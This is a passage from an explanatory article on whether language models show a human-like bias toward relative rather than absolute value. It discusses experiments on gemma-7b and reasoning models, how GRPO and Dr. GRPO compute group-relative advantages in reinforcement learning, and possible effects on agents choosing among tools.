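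Another possible cause is the extra training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant. The researchers ran the dollar task on gemma-7b, a model without this training. Ideally, it would have chosen the option with the higher relative value 62.5% of the time. It did so 61% of the time with the neutral record and 91% with comparisons, so assistant training isn't necessary for the bias.

They also recorded the activity of 3,072 units in gemma-7b's final layer just before it answered. With the neutral record, 19% of the units tracked differences in absolute value and 3% tracked differences in relative value. With comparisons, 2% tracked absolute differences and 72% tracked relative ones. The wording strongly affected the model's internal activity, though some units may only have reflected the choice the model was about to make.

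The bias could come from how these models process text or from their training text. People often describe things by comparing them, and a model trained to imitate their writing may learn to do the same. The experiments do not separate these two possible causes, and they do not show that people have the bias for the same reason.

### Are newer models different?

All the models in these experiments were replaced by newer ones long ago. The closest recent evidence comes from *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), in which Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik gave 20 models choices between two gambles. Some prompts stated the odds, and others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs.

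The reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose much like an agent that always takes the option with the higher average payoff. Across conditions, their choices correlated with that agent's at 0.86 or more, compared with less than 0.5 for the conversational models. Showing past payoffs instead of stated odds changed the conversational models' choices greatly, but changed those of the three reasoning models only moderately. It affected some smaller open reasoning models more than these three.

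This suggests that the best reasoning models might pass the critical test, since they can work out averages from a record. But the gambles had no learning contexts, so the experiment could not reveal a preference for whatever had ranked higher before. Other recent studies don't test for this preference either. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) used tasks with only two options, so the options could not be recombined. *When Greedy Wins* trained language models on slot-machine problems to study how they explore.

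More capable models can still be affected by context. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the frontier models were the most sensitive to changes in how a problem was presented. However, this effect comes from the prompt at the time of choice rather than from the alternatives an option appeared with during learning.

### Rewards that depend on the other answers

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, and one popular method measures each reward against others from the same small group. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model answers the same prompt several times. An automatic checker typically gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. The training program then converts every reward into a score called an advantage:

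advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the rewards in the group differ. A positive advantage makes an answer more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. With groups of four, the scores are:

| Rewards | Average | Standard deviation | Each correct answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
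| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

In a group of four, a correct answer counts three times as much when the other three are wrong as when two of the others are right. The formula resembles models of human learning that subtract a context's average and rescale what is left. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the group. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) used one model's success rates to estimate that this would happen in 44% of groups of eight on a large set of mathematics problems.

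### Should the trainer divide by the spread?

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, criticised dividing by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. In a group of eight answers, the division doubles the centred rewards if four are correct and triples them if only one is.

They also found that GRPO can teach a model to write longer answers when it is wrong. GRPO averages over the tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer, so each token of a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty than each token of a short wrong answer.

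Dr. GRPO, an alternative to GRPO, does not divide by length or by the standard deviation, but still subtracts the group average. A small model trained with it on mathematics problems gave much shorter wrong answers than with GRPO and was no less accurate. This is good evidence against dividing by length, but weaker evidence against dividing by the standard deviation, because the experiment removed both divisions at once.

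Some descriptions exaggerate the effect of the scaling. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes GRPO as giving prompts with nearly unanimous results larger advantages than evenly split ones. Only the odd answer out gets an unusually large score. Bay and Yearick show that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the strength of the whole group's update is proportional to the standard deviation under GRPO and to its square under Dr. GRPO:

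| Correct answers out of eight | Strength with GRPO | Strength with Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

An evenly split group therefore has the most influence under either method. With the division, a group with one correct answer has 66% as much influence as an evenly split group, compared with 44% without it.

*DisCO* (2025) objects that Dr. GRPO still weights questions unevenly, by p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate. But trying to raise the average success rate produces this same weighting, so whether to call it a bias depends on the goal. The division can also help with hard questions. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick with 6,000 separate prompts, the success rate on the quarter that started out hardest reached 99% with the division and 88% without it.

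### Where the parallel with animals ends

Subtracting a group's average reward doesn't change which answer is best, and on average it need not change what the model learns. Suppose a model gives a right and a wrong answer equally often. If the rewards are 1 and 0, it learns only when it gives the right answer. Subtracting the average of 0.5 changes the rewards to +0.5 and −0.5, so the model learns half as much from the right answer but also learns to avoid the wrong one. The average change is the same, but training is less erratic.

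*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that when a small group contains both right and wrong answers, its average tends to overstate the success rate on a hard prompt, which makes success look less exceptional than it is. If the true success rate is 5%, a group of eight with one correct answer has an average of 12.5%. But across all groups, including those whose answers are all right or all wrong, subtracting the group's own average only multiplies the expected update by a constant, which is 7/8 for groups of eight.

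The relative learners described earlier go wrong because they store the centred reward as an option's value and reuse it when that option appears in a new pair. GRPO uses each advantage once to adjust the model, then discards it.

The model also has to answer whichever prompt it gets, so a correct answer that scores 1.73 on a hard prompt is never an alternative to one that scores 0.58 on an easy prompt. The unequal scores can affect which skills improve first. If the model can't master everything, they may also affect which skills it ends up with, but that isn't a preference for C over B.

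### Agents that meet old options in new company

An agent could still show this bias if it learned preferences among things that reappear in new combinations, such as software tools. Suppose a developer trains an agent on some jobs where tool A works 90% of the time and tool B 60%, and on others where tool C works 40% of the time and tool D 10%. A later job offers only B and C.

An agent that has learned how often each tool works will pick B. But one that has learned a general readiness to use each tool, like the policy-gradient learner with one strength per option, may pick C and fail on 60% of these jobs instead of 40%. Going back to raw rewards wouldn't prevent this, because subtracting a baseline doesn't change the gap within each pair, and such a learner learns from that gap. A baseline does no harm in the choices an agent practises, but this doesn't guarantee that the agent will choose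 well in new ones.

This inference comes from simple learning rules, not from studies of language models trained with GRPO. Such a model can read a tool's description and reason about it, which might override a learned preference. Hayes and colleagues caution that their transfer tests are artificial and that nobody knows how often the bias would cause harm in real use.

The inference suggests some precautions. A developer could train the agent on mixed sets of tools, as practice with mixed pairs helped people in the experiments by Juechems and colleagues. The agent could also record each tool's success rate and state an estimate before choosing. Stating estimates worked for GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-70B in experiments with slot machines, but no experiment has yet shown that it works for a current agent choosing among tools.
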